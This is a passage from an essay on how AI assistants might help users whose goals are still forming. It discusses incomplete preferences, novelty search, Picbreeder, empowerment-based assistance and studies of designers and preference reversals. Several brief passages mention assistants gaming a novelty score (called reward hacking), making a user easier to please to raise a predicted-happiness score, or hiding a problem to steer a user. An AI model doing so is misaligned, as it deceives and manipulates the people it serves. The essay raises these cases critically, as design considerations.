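Suppose a graphic designer who loves ornament is trying to learn to appreciate plain posters. She keeps adding borders, then makes herself remove most of them. An assistant that infers her goal from her choices might conclude that she likes borders and start suggesting them. It would be right about her present taste, but its suggestions would make that taste harder to change.

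Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that such cases call for a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked the outdoors, the challenge and the chance to clear his mind, so he set out to enjoy running and eventually did. At first he had just enough reason to run, and he gained more as it got easier and he noticed new things to like. He adds that people rarely understand their goals fully, so the music student's inability to explain hers is not unusual.

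Katsafanas accepts that people set out to acquire new values, but he objects to Callard's explanation of how they do it. His own explanation is more useful to an assistant, because the designer can say that she admires a colleague's plain posters and the assistant can help her study them. But Katsafanas also observes that Callard's aspirants all have clear models, people who already hold the value the aspirants are trying to acquire. A designer working towards a style that nobody has practised has no such models, so she and the assistant will find it much harder to tell whether she is getting closer.

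### Two logos

Decision theorists can describe an unformed goal as incomplete preferences, such as the user's when choosing between the architecture walk and a day on the river. Suppose a designer has made two logos for a bakery. Logo A is a friendly, hand-drawn loaf, and logo B is a single letter that stays clear at the size of a postage stamp. She has no preference between them. She then fixes a clumsy line in A to make A+, which she prefers to A, but she still has no preference between A+ and B.

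As with the free coffee on the day trip, the small improvement would have settled the choice for an indifferent person. No single utility function *u* can represent her judgements. Such a function treats a lack of preference as a tie, so the three steps are:

1. She prefers neither A nor B, so *u*(A) = *u*(B).
2. She prefers A+ to A, so *u*(A+) > *u*(A).
3. Therefore *u*(A+) > *u*(B), which means that she should prefer A+ to B. She doesn't.

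Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. A defender of utility functions could reply that she overlooks small differences. Suppose she notices only differences greater than 0.5, and A is worth 10, B 10.3 and A+ 10.6. She would notice that A+ is better than A but see no difference between B and either of them. We can test this explanation with a second improvement, A++. If she also notices that A++ is better than A+, it must be worth more than 11.1, and she should then prefer it to B. If she still has no preference between A++ and B, the explanation fails.

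Another defence is that she will eventually have to choose, and choosing requires a single scale. *Is choosing your favorite an optimization problem* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that people can think about options along many dimensions but argues that they have to map those dimensions onto one scale of preference to compare the options. However, the designer might send B to the bakery because the deadline has arrived or because a coin came up heads, and her choice wouldn't show that B was worth more to her. According to the entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often lack complete preferences and don't need them. For example, someone who likes one option best can choose it without ranking the others.

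The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes incomplete preferences by how a person could complete them. There may be only one way, which she would find by learning more or thinking harder, as with an undiscovered goal. There may be several ways, and nothing yet determines which she will take, as with an unformed goal. Or she may never be able to compare the options. The logo test doesn't separate these cases, because the designer gives the same answers today in all of them.

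### A set of utility functions

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to represent incomplete preferences, including utilities made up of several numbers. One way is to use a set of utility functions and count the designer as preferring X to Y only if every function in the set scores X higher. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set, with a slightly different rule for ties, can represent preferences over lotteries that meet the usual conditions except completeness.

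In the logo example, one function might put friendliness first and the other clarity. The table adds two more logos, C and D.

| Logo | Friendliness first | Clarity first | Does another logo beat it on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | Yes, A+ |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4.5 | No |
| B | 4 | 8 | No |
| C | 3.5 | 7 | Yes, B |
| D | 5 | 5 | No |

The assistant can discard A and C, because each scores lower than some other logo on both functions. It then offers the designer A+, B and D. D is a dull compromise, but this rule is too weak to remove it. Whatever weights the designer gave the two functions, either A+ or B would score at least 6.25, while D would score 5. A stricter rule could therefore drop D and still leave the choice between A+ and B open.

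An assistant that treated the two functions as guesses about a hidden goal would average them. With equal weights, A+ scores 6.5 and B scores 6, so it would recommend A+. With weights of 40% and 60%, A+ scores 6.1 and B scores 6.4, so it would recommend B. If the designer has a hidden goal, the weights are the probabilities that each guess is right. If her goal is unformed, neither guess is right yet, and the recommendation depends on weights that have no basis in her preferences.

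This model also shows how specifying an end differs from adopting one. If the bakery decides to print the logo on tiny stickers and the designer drops the function that puts friendliness first, she comes to prefer B to A+. Removing functions from the set can add preferences but never reverse one. Adopting an end may require a function that was never in the set, such as one that values a link with the street's history. If the new function replaces the old ones, it can reverse any preference, including the one for A+ over A.

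Incomplete preferences can leave the designer worse off. She might swap A+ for B, since she prefers neither, and later swap B for A for the same reason, ending up with a logo she likes less than the one she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up, but she or the assistant then has to keep the earlier versions.

### Standards for the assistant's role

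Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks, and contexts in which people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. They say a general-purpose assistant can't take a person's preferences as its target, because preferences change over time and between contexts. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles. A tool with a narrow job would follow criteria specific to that job, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer these ideas as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for any of them.

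People already judge some professionals this way. A good editor can help a novelist who doesn't know how her book will end, and another editor could judge whether the comments on a draft were useful without knowing the ending either.

For the bakery logo, a standard of this kind might ask the assistant to:

- show the designer both A+ and B, and tell her that nothing she has said so far favours either;
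- treat "I quite like the loaf" as a passing reaction until she says that she has decided;
- point out problems that matter whichever logo she picks, such as a close resemblance to another bakery's trademark;
- keep the versions she has discarded, along with her reasons for discarding them;
- ask before doing anything that is hard to undo, such as sending a logo to the sign-maker;
- avoid steering her towards whatever is easiest for it to draw.

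The assistant can do all of this without estimating her utility function. It still has to use judgement, because showing her every undecided option would exhaust her, and choosing which to show affects what she ends up wanting.

### Telling help from harm

The main objection is that an assistant with no target can't tell whether it is helping. Suppose the assistant shows the designer B first, and she spends three weeks developing it. If she would have been just as pleased with A+, there is no way to tell whether the assistant helped her or wasted her time. Worse, an assistant that talked her into a logo she would otherwise have disliked could claim that she had formed a new goal.

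Part of the reply is that her preferences, though incomplete, still rank some options. Replacing A+ with A makes the result worse under every function in her set, so the assistant can recognise that as harm. She also has settled goals outside the logo, such as meeting the deadline and staying within the bakery's budget. The standards for the assistant's role also forbid some conduct whatever she ends up wanting. The assistant fails her if it hides the trademark problem to keep her interested in B, even if she loves the result.

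These replies don't settle whether A+ or B was the better logo to develop. Someone who thinks goals are made in the work can accept this, because there may be no answer. Giving the assistant a target would produce an answer, but only by adding a ranking the designer doesn't have. It is harder to judge a case where the designer comes to like B because the assistant pushed it. Her final approval can't show that the push was acceptable, and deciding when such a push is acceptable requires a rule for choosing among changing goals.

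A critic could still argue that the designer has had a higher-order goal all along, which is a logo that she and the bakery will be happy with. The assistant could aim for this and treat A+ and B as ways of reaching it. Katsafanas's running story supports this argument, since he already had the desires that got him started. The goal is also specific enough to rule out an illegible logo or one that the bakery would be embarrassed to put on its van.

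Some higher-order goal is probably almost always present, but it can be too vague for the assistant to choose between the remaining options, just as "a good day out" was too vague for choosing between the buildings and the river. The assistant could make the goal more precise by predicting how happy the designer will be with each logo. But if her happiness depends on which logo she spends three weeks developing, the assistant may predict that she would be equally happy with either. It would also score well by making her easier to please, which is not what she asked for when she said she wanted to be happy with the result.

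The critic can make a similar point about the standards, because being a good assistant is also a goal. It concerns the assistant's conduct, so it can be fairly settled while the designer's goal is still open. But it is vague in the same way as "welcoming". The people who write the standards would have to specify, for example, how strongly an assistant may recommend B before it is pushing the designer, and they may not know until they have seen designers work with the assistant.

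## Search without a target, or keep the user's options open

Until the bakery's designer knows whether she wants the loaf or the letter, an assistant has no way to score the finished logo. It could instead measure how much each new draft differs from earlier ones, and keep producing drafts that differ more. Or it could count the logos she can still reach from the current draft, and try to keep that number high. Researchers have developed both ideas, though mostly for other problems. Both methods optimise something other than the quality of the final product.

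### Searching for novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that scoring a search by how close it is to its goal can lead it into a dead end. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. She has to push her fingers together before she can free them, so a score for pulling them apart would penalise the move that works.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal. It is an evolutionary algorithm, which means that it keeps a population of candidates, copies some of them with random changes, and repeats. Each round has four steps:

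1. Try out every candidate and describe its behaviour with numbers of a kind that the researchers chose in advance.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The average distance to them is the candidate's novelty.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Copy the most novel candidates, with random changes, to make new ones.

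The novelty *ρ* of a candidate *x* is therefore

*ρ*(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

where *d*₁ is the distance to the most similar behaviour, *d*₂ the distance to the next, and so on. If *k* is 3, a candidate at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its neighbours scores 2, and one at distances of 6, 7 and 8 scores 7. The search copies the candidate that scores 7, and its descendants gradually fill the empty region around it. Novelty there then falls, and the search moves on. The archive discourages it from going back over old ground.

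Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, evolving the small neural network that steered it. For novelty search, they defined the robot's behaviour as its position when time ran out. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with an objective, which scored the robot by how close that position was to the goal, and with random selection. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

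| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | none reported |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal. Objective-based search rewarded robots for entering them and then penalised any robot that backed out. Under novelty search, a dead end stopped earning points once a few robots had reached it. Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, taking about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for objective-based search.

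Removing two outer walls ruined this advantage, because a robot could then wander into the empty space outside and end up somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. The description of behaviour also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour solely by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corners counted as the same.

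The researchers in these experiments knew the goal and checked every robot against it to decide when to stop. The experiments are therefore evidence about cases where the goal is clear but the route to it is misleading. The designer's problem is different because her goal is still forming. She has nothing fixed to check results against, so she has to notice when one is worth keeping. Lehman and Stanley also warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than using objectives, and they suggest refining its rough solutions with an ordinary objective.

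### Picbreeder

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to around 2016, worked this way. The site showed a visitor 15 images. The visitor picked one or more they liked, and the site bred new images from them by making random changes. Visitors could publish a result, and others could carry on from it. Each image came from a small neural network that took the position of a point and returned its brightness or colour, and the site made its random changes to these networks.

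*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes how one of the site's best-known images, a skull, emerged after 74 generations. People had picked its ancestors, which resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, because they liked them, not because they were looking for a skull. Newcomers without a plan often found an appealing image within 10 to 30 generations, while people who wanted a particular picture often got frustrated.

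Woolley and Stanley then tried to evolve six of the site's images again, with each image as the target. They used the same software but replaced the visitor's choice with a score for resemblance to the target. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
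| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp (an abstract image) | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The only successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations. On Picbreeder, the eye's ancestors had looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, so selecting for resemblance would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made this more likely still. Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. The new crescents had 26 connections on average, compared with seven in the original.

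The comparison is weaker evidence against searching for a target than it looks. A run that targeted the skull tried up to 4.5 million images, while the lineage that first produced it took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100. But the skull is one of thousands of published images, and Woolley and Stanley chose it after somebody had found it. They accept that the software has produced it only once, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance to the final picture is a poor guide for this kind of search, but it doesn't show that browsing will find a picture somebody needs.

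Woolley and Stanley suggest judging such a process by whether it regularly produces interesting things, rather than by whether it reaches a particular one. That standard suits the user who would have been as happy on the river as on her architecture walk, but not a client who has ordered a skull and needs one.

### The same skull built in two ways

Other methods can reproduce the skull easily. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy it by gradient descent. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts the strength of every connection in a network to reduce the error. The copy looked effectively identical to the original. They then drew what each neuron contributed as a separate picture, for both the network behind the original and the one behind the copy.

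In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the copy, the intermediate pictures form a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the final layer. Adjusting one connection in the Picbreeder network changes how wide the mouth opens, and adjusting another makes the skull wink. In the copy, adjusting a connection distorts the face. Someone whose goal is still forming will probably want to change the picture next, so the Picbreeder version would be much more useful to her.

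It is less clear that searching without a target produced the orderly structure. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that the number of layers and the pattern of connections also matter. When they kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained it on the target image, some of the order came back. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others from an ordinary trained network, which cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343. Three other methods of shrinking networks to the same size produced none of this order by their measure. Their networks all had a target, so searching without one can't be the only way to get an orderly structure.

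An orderly structure also makes only some changes easy. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks to change one part of a picture, such as opening and closing the skull's mouth 30 times. The Picbreeder skull kept the rest of its face, while the copies gradually decayed. But when the change was an X painted across one side, the Picbreeder skull decayed too. Most of the tested changes came from adjusting the Picbreeder networks, which favoured those networks. But the skull also held up better than the copies on two changes drawn by an image-editing program. Stanley helped create both Picbreeder and novelty search, so the separate work by Do and colleagues is a useful check.

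### Deciding which differences matter

The maze without outer walls shows that a search can keep producing differences that nobody cares about. *Quality-diversity* search is meant to avoid this by looking for the best example of each kind. In MAP-Elites, a 2015 version by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, the researcher divides possible designs into cells, for example by a logo's drawing style and number of colours. The algorithm alters an existing logo and puts the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the new logo scores higher than the one already there.

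Suppose each logo gets a score out of 10 for how legible it is at the size of a postage stamp. A hand-drawn logo in two colours scores 6, then a new one of the same kind scores 7 and replaces it. A hand-drawn logo in one colour scores only 4, but it stays because it has its own cell, whereas an ordinary optimiser would have discarded it. The designer ends up with a range of logos, each the most legible of its kind found so far. This works well when part of her goal is settled and the rest is open. However, somebody has to pick the cells before the search starts, and a grid of drawing styles and colours would lead her to a logo that refers to the street's history only by luck.

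Keeping this variety can help even when there is a target. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that earlier attempts to re-evolve Picbreeder images worked better with quality-diversity search than with a single objective.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to decide which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can score well on any hand-written formula for novelty by producing trivial variations, which is reward hacking again. OMNI chooses the next task for an agent that is learning to play a game. It favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed, since these are probably neither too easy nor impossible. The language model then labels each task as interesting or boring to people, given what the agent can already do. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight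 of boring tasks by 0.001, so the agent would practise an interesting task about a thousand times as often as a boring one with the same recent progress.

In a game similar to Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Agents learned better with OMNI than when they picked tasks at random or by recent progress alone. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and most people would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood after six is dull. The test doesn't show whether a language model could tell which of two decent logos a particular designer would want to pursue.

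Earle and colleagues gave language models a harder test by having them use Picbreeder. Ten agents, built on models that can process images, chose, published and rated pictures in a shared archive. The researchers found the human archive more evocative and more diverse than the agents'. People took bigger leaps between published images, and one human lineage went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. Giving the agents a wide range of personalities increased variety on several measures, but it also added nondescript, noisy images to the archive. The researchers based their overall judgment partly on their own impressions, and other models might do better, but the results suggest that a language model's idea of what is interesting can't yet replace the user's.

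Picbreeder users still express a preference with each choice, which critics could take as proof that the target never went away. But picking the most appealing of 15 pictures requires much less than stating what the final picture should be, and a person can do it before she has a goal. This takes time, since she would have to look through about 1,100 pictures to repeat a journey as long as the skull's. An assistant can do some of the exploring for her. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2021) tested an assistant with professional sound designers that suggests new sounds and adjusts to their reactions.

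### Counting what the user can still do

The other proposal leaves the exploring to the user and tries to increase what she can achieve. It uses *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the series of actions she takes and *S* is the situation that results. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that knowing her actions would reveal about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions, so it doesn't depend on what she wants. If each series of actions has only one possible result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach.

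Suppose the designer can choose from three drawings of the loaf, four styles of lettering and two colour schemes. She can reach

3 × 4 × 2 = 24

logos, which gives her log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits of empowerment. If the assistant merges everything into a single image and she can then change only the colour scheme, she has two logos left, or 1 bit. An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore keeps the parts separate, and it can work this out without knowing which logo she prefers.

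Empowerment measures how much the user controls the outcome, not just how many outcomes are possible. If the software picked the lettering at random regardless of what she did, all 24 logos could still appear, but she would control only the loaf and the colours. Her empowerment would then be about 2.6 bits, because she could choose between six combinations.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to assistance in *AvE*. Empowerment is hard to calculate when movement is continuous, so they used a faster substitute based on how widely the outcomes of random actions spread. Their assistant avoided some mistakes that goal-inferring assistants make when the goal is ambiguous or missing from the list of candidates. In a user study, it helped people land a simulated spacecraft.

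*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the method practical for larger problems. Its system learns a compact summary of which situations tend to follow from a person's actions, and uses it to estimate the person's empowerment. The system did better than earlier methods in simulated tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. As in the spacecraft study, the person being helped already had a goal that the assistant didn't know. The results support empowerment as an alternative to inferring a hidden goal, but the experiments didn't cover goals that are still forming.

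Work on language models comes closer to that case. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant to write only code it could predict with confidence and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a user study, 18 programmers preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

Stopping at the real choices seems right for a user who hasn't decided what to build. An ordinary assistant might guess and carry on, and she would have to undo its guess before considering anything else. But predictable code can also commit her to something. If most projects of a certain kind use the same database, the assistant may set it up without asking, and she may find a month later that it rules out a feature she now wants.

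### When open options get in the way

Counting options has the same problem as measuring novelty, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. Adjusting the connections in the copied skull produces many different pictures, so a plain count could rate it as highly as the original, even if the changes smear the face when the designer wants to open the mouth. One could count only outcomes that people would recognise as distinct, perhaps with a language model as judge, but that brings back the difficulties of OMNI.

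The count also doesn't account for what she knows. The 24 logos are no use to her if she doesn't realise that the parts are separate. The assistant can tell her, but the options it shows her may affect what she comes to want.

Keeping options open can also stop the designer from finishing. Sending a logo to the sign-maker reduces 24 possibilities to one, so an assistant that maximized only the number of available logos would advise her never to send it. A defender of this approach can reply that the assistant should look further ahead, because a sign can attract customers to the bakery and give its owner new choices. The advice then depends on how far ahead the assistant looks, since sending the logo looks like a loss over a week but may look like a gain over a year.

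The assistant could instead weigh the cost of waiting against the chance of a better logo. Suppose another week costs the bakery £300 in lost sales, and there is a 10% chance that the designer will find a logo worth £1,000 more to the bakery. Waiting is worth £100 on average and costs £300, so the designer should finish. But the assistant would have to estimate how much better the new logo would be, which counting options was supposed to avoid. It is simpler to treat the deadline as a settled goal and keep options open only until then. The assistant can also save the separate parts so the bakery can revise its menus and bags after the sign is up.

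Protecting other people's options is harder. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner simulated assistants that worked for one person in a space shared with others. Maximising that person's empowerment could sharply reduce another person's rewards and control over the environment. Maximising both people's empowerment reduced this harm, but the assistant then helped its own user somewhat less.

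The logo example shows why adding people's options together isn't enough to decide who should control each choice. Suppose the baker wants to choose the colours. If the designer controls everything, she has 4.6 bits and the baker has none. If the baker chooses between the two colour schemes, the designer keeps 12 combinations of loaf and lettering, or 3.6 bits, and the baker gains 1 bit. The total is 4.6 bits either way, so the assistant can't use it to choose between the arrangements. Whether the baker should choose the colours depends on what they have agreed and on whose bakery it is.

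## Are goals found or made? Evidence from designers, artists and buyers

Before the bakery's designer has drawn anything, she may already prefer the loaf to the letter without knowing it, or she may have no preference until she has worked on one of them. If her goal already exists, an assistant that predicts "loaf" before she starts is already right or wrong. If she forms her goal during the work, the prediction can't be wrong about it yet, although the assistant can still misjudge how she will react to a draft. Studies of designers, artists and buyers offer some evidence about which of these happens.

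### A school on a sloping site

Schön (1983), in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, analysed a twenty-minute meeting between an architecture teacher, whom he calls Quist, and a student, Petra. She was designing a school and had got stuck because her building wouldn't fit the contours of the land. Quist told her to impose a geometry on the site, even an arbitrary one, and see what followed. He took her three L-shaped classroom blocks and set them into the slope at different levels. The land dropped up to 15 feet, so there could be 5-foot steps between the blocks, which left nooks about as high as the tallest child.

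Petra had thought of the gallery behind the classrooms as a way through the building. In Quist's drawing it marked the changes of level and gave views down the slope, and he decided that "in a very minor way" it had become the major thing. He then rejected where Petra had put the administration offices because it would ruin the whole idea, which had not existed twenty minutes earlier.

Schön describes design as a conversation with the materials. Each change has effects that the designer didn't intend, and those effects suggest the next change. Bennett (1996), in *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, quotes him as saying that there is no direct path from a designer's intention to the outcome.

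The gallery looks like a goal that Quist made by drawing, though he judged every change by standards he had brought with him, such as ease of movement and where the sun would fall. Petra also remarked that you can know a shape is wrong long before you can say why, which is what someone with an undiscovered goal might say. We don't know whether the gallery would still have ended up at the centre of the design if Quist had started from a different geometry. If so, his standards probably favoured it all along. Schön analysed only one session, and he notes that Quist's skill may hide the false starts from which designers usually learn.

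### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Each worked alone for two and a half hours, thinking aloud, and could ask for information sheets on subjects such as the client, the passengers and the materials. Five design teachers then scored the designs from 1 to 10.

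None of the nine designers treated the brief as fixed. In the 26th minute, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked about the train's toilets and was shocked to learn that they already emptied onto the track. He decided to change that too, and began designing a container that would suck in litter and compress it. His design got the highest score for creativity, 7.6, and the second-highest overall. The designer with the highest overall score, 7.0, expanded the task from a bin to a whole system, then cut it back and dropped another idea for lack of time.

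Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than fixing the problem first. This process is known as *co-evolution*. A designer notices a pattern in part of the problem and sketches a partial solution from it, and the sketch changes how she sees the problem. A later study of teamwork, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, found that such episodes occurred regularly and tended to accompany expressions of uncertainty. However, someone who says "I'm not sure" may already have a preference she hasn't identified, or she may not have formed one yet.

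All nine designers decided that the train should collect newspapers separately, and each thought the idea was original. So did all 21 students who had done the same task in an earlier study. The idea was so common because the information sheets mentioned that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that passengers left some on the luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway was considering recycling.

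The 30 people converged on an idea, but this is poor evidence that they shared a hidden goal, because they all worked from the same information. The final designs still varied, from a newspaper holder beside each bin to a rack on the end wall of each compartment. That variation doesn't show that the designers made their goals either, since nine people whose tastes were already settled but different would also produce different designs. The designer who learned about the toilets could also have either found or made his goal. He may have objected to dumping waste on the track all along, or he may have formed that objection only because he happened to think of a hole in the floor.

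### Art students choosing what to draw

In a study published in 1971 and reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels observed 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each student chose from 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a gear shift, then arranged his selection on a table and made a drawing. An observer recorded how many objects he touched, how unusual his choices were, and how thoroughly he explored the objects before he started. Five artists and critics rated the drawings without knowing whose they were.

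The students who explored more beforehand produced drawings that the judges considered more original. The correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between exploration and craftsmanship was 0.28, which was not statistically significant. Individual judges agreed rather weakly. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality.

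They also used photographs to measure how late in the session each drawing's final structure appeared. This bears more directly on whether goals are made, because a student whose structure appears late might be forming his goal as he draws. Lateness had practically no correlation with originality (0.08). In his 2014 introduction, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that the higher ratings went to drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes, but this measure from the original article doesn't support that. How far a drawing departed from the objects on the table did correlate with originality, at 0.61, though a student could have planned such a departure before he started.

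Even if a drawing's structure emerged late, that would not show whether the artist had found the goal or made it. Csikszentmihalyi tells of an artist who drew the grapes because he had spent summers at his uncle's vineyard, an attachment he had before he began the drawing. Yet artists who worked in this exploratory way also reported that the drawing eventually took on a life of its own.

Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, reports that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that the exploratory ones had been far more successful. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art. (Sawyer gives the drawing sessions a one-hour limit, but the 1971 article states that there was none.) The careers suggest that exploration is associated with success as an artist, though people who explore more may differ in other ways.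 They don't show whether the exploratory students were finding their goals or making them.

These studies follow each person along a single route, so they can't show where another route would have led. In choice experiments, researchers can change the question or the starting point and see whether the answer changes.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare pairs of bets like this one:

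| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safe bet but named a higher selling price for the risky one, a pattern called *preference reversal*. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with controls for possible explanations such as poor incentives and confusion, and the reversals persisted.

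A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. If both answers come from a single ranking, at least one method of asking must distort it. Such a ranking could still exist, just as a person has a weight even when two bathroom scales give different readings. This is still a problem for elicitation, because an assistant that asks the designer which logo she prefers could infer a different utility function than it would if it asked her to price each logo.

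### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tried to change people's valuations of products with an unrelated number. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Their answers could decide whether they bought a product but not what they paid for it, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

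The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products, for students whose numbers were in the lowest, middle and highest fifths.

| Student's number | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The highest fifth offered about three times as much as the lowest, and offered more for the trackball than the lowest fifth did for the keyboard. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

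Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine, and her number is 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25. Her range doesn't determine her answer, but if she says yes, she will then price the rare wine above $25 to be consistent. An assistant that saw only her later answers could fit a neat utility function to them and wrongly conclude that the whole function existed from the start.

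This experiment is better evidence that people make some preferences, because an arbitrary starting point affected their final answers. But it mostly affected the amounts, not the rankings. The students may have known how much they liked the wine but had trouble putting it into dollars.

In a second experiment, 132 people, most of them students, heard an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10¢, others whether they would do it for 50¢, and a third group saw no price. Everyone then stated, nine times, the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 39.8¢ in the 10¢ group, 59.6¢ in the 50¢ group and 43.9¢ in the group that saw no price. Not knowing what the sound was like can't easily explain the difference, because everyone had already heard it. Across six experiments, Ariely and colleagues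 found that experience did not reduce the suggested price's effect.

The starting price could also limit how much experience people got. They heard the sound again only if a randomly drawn price between 5¢ and 100¢ was higher than the price they had asked for, and low draws were more likely. If the probability fell linearly to zero at 100¢, someone who asked for 60¢ would hear the sound in about 18% of rounds, and someone who asked for 40¢ in about 40%. Like the user who gave up on boat trips after a wet one, people who asked for high prices had fewer chances to reconsider.

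In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. Students tended to treat hearing a professor read poetry as a pleasure when they considered whether they would pay for it, and as a chore when they considered whether they would listen for money.

Attempts to repeat the pricing results have had mixed success. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on the prices people gave for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate effect across many studies. Arbitrary starting points probably affect some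 valuations, but the threefold difference in the first experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### Discovering preferences through practice

Plott had helped to confirm preference reversals, but in 1996 he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences rather than making them up as they go. On this view, people need practice, feedback and good incentives before their choices reflect their preferences, and anomalies such as preference reversals come from inexperience.

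Some experiments fit this well. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with people who showed preference reversals, and each reversal cost those people money. The bakery's designer would lose in the same way by swapping A+ for B and then B for A. The reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. James Cox and Grether (1996) reported that people's bids in repeated auctions generally agreed with their choices by the fifth round.

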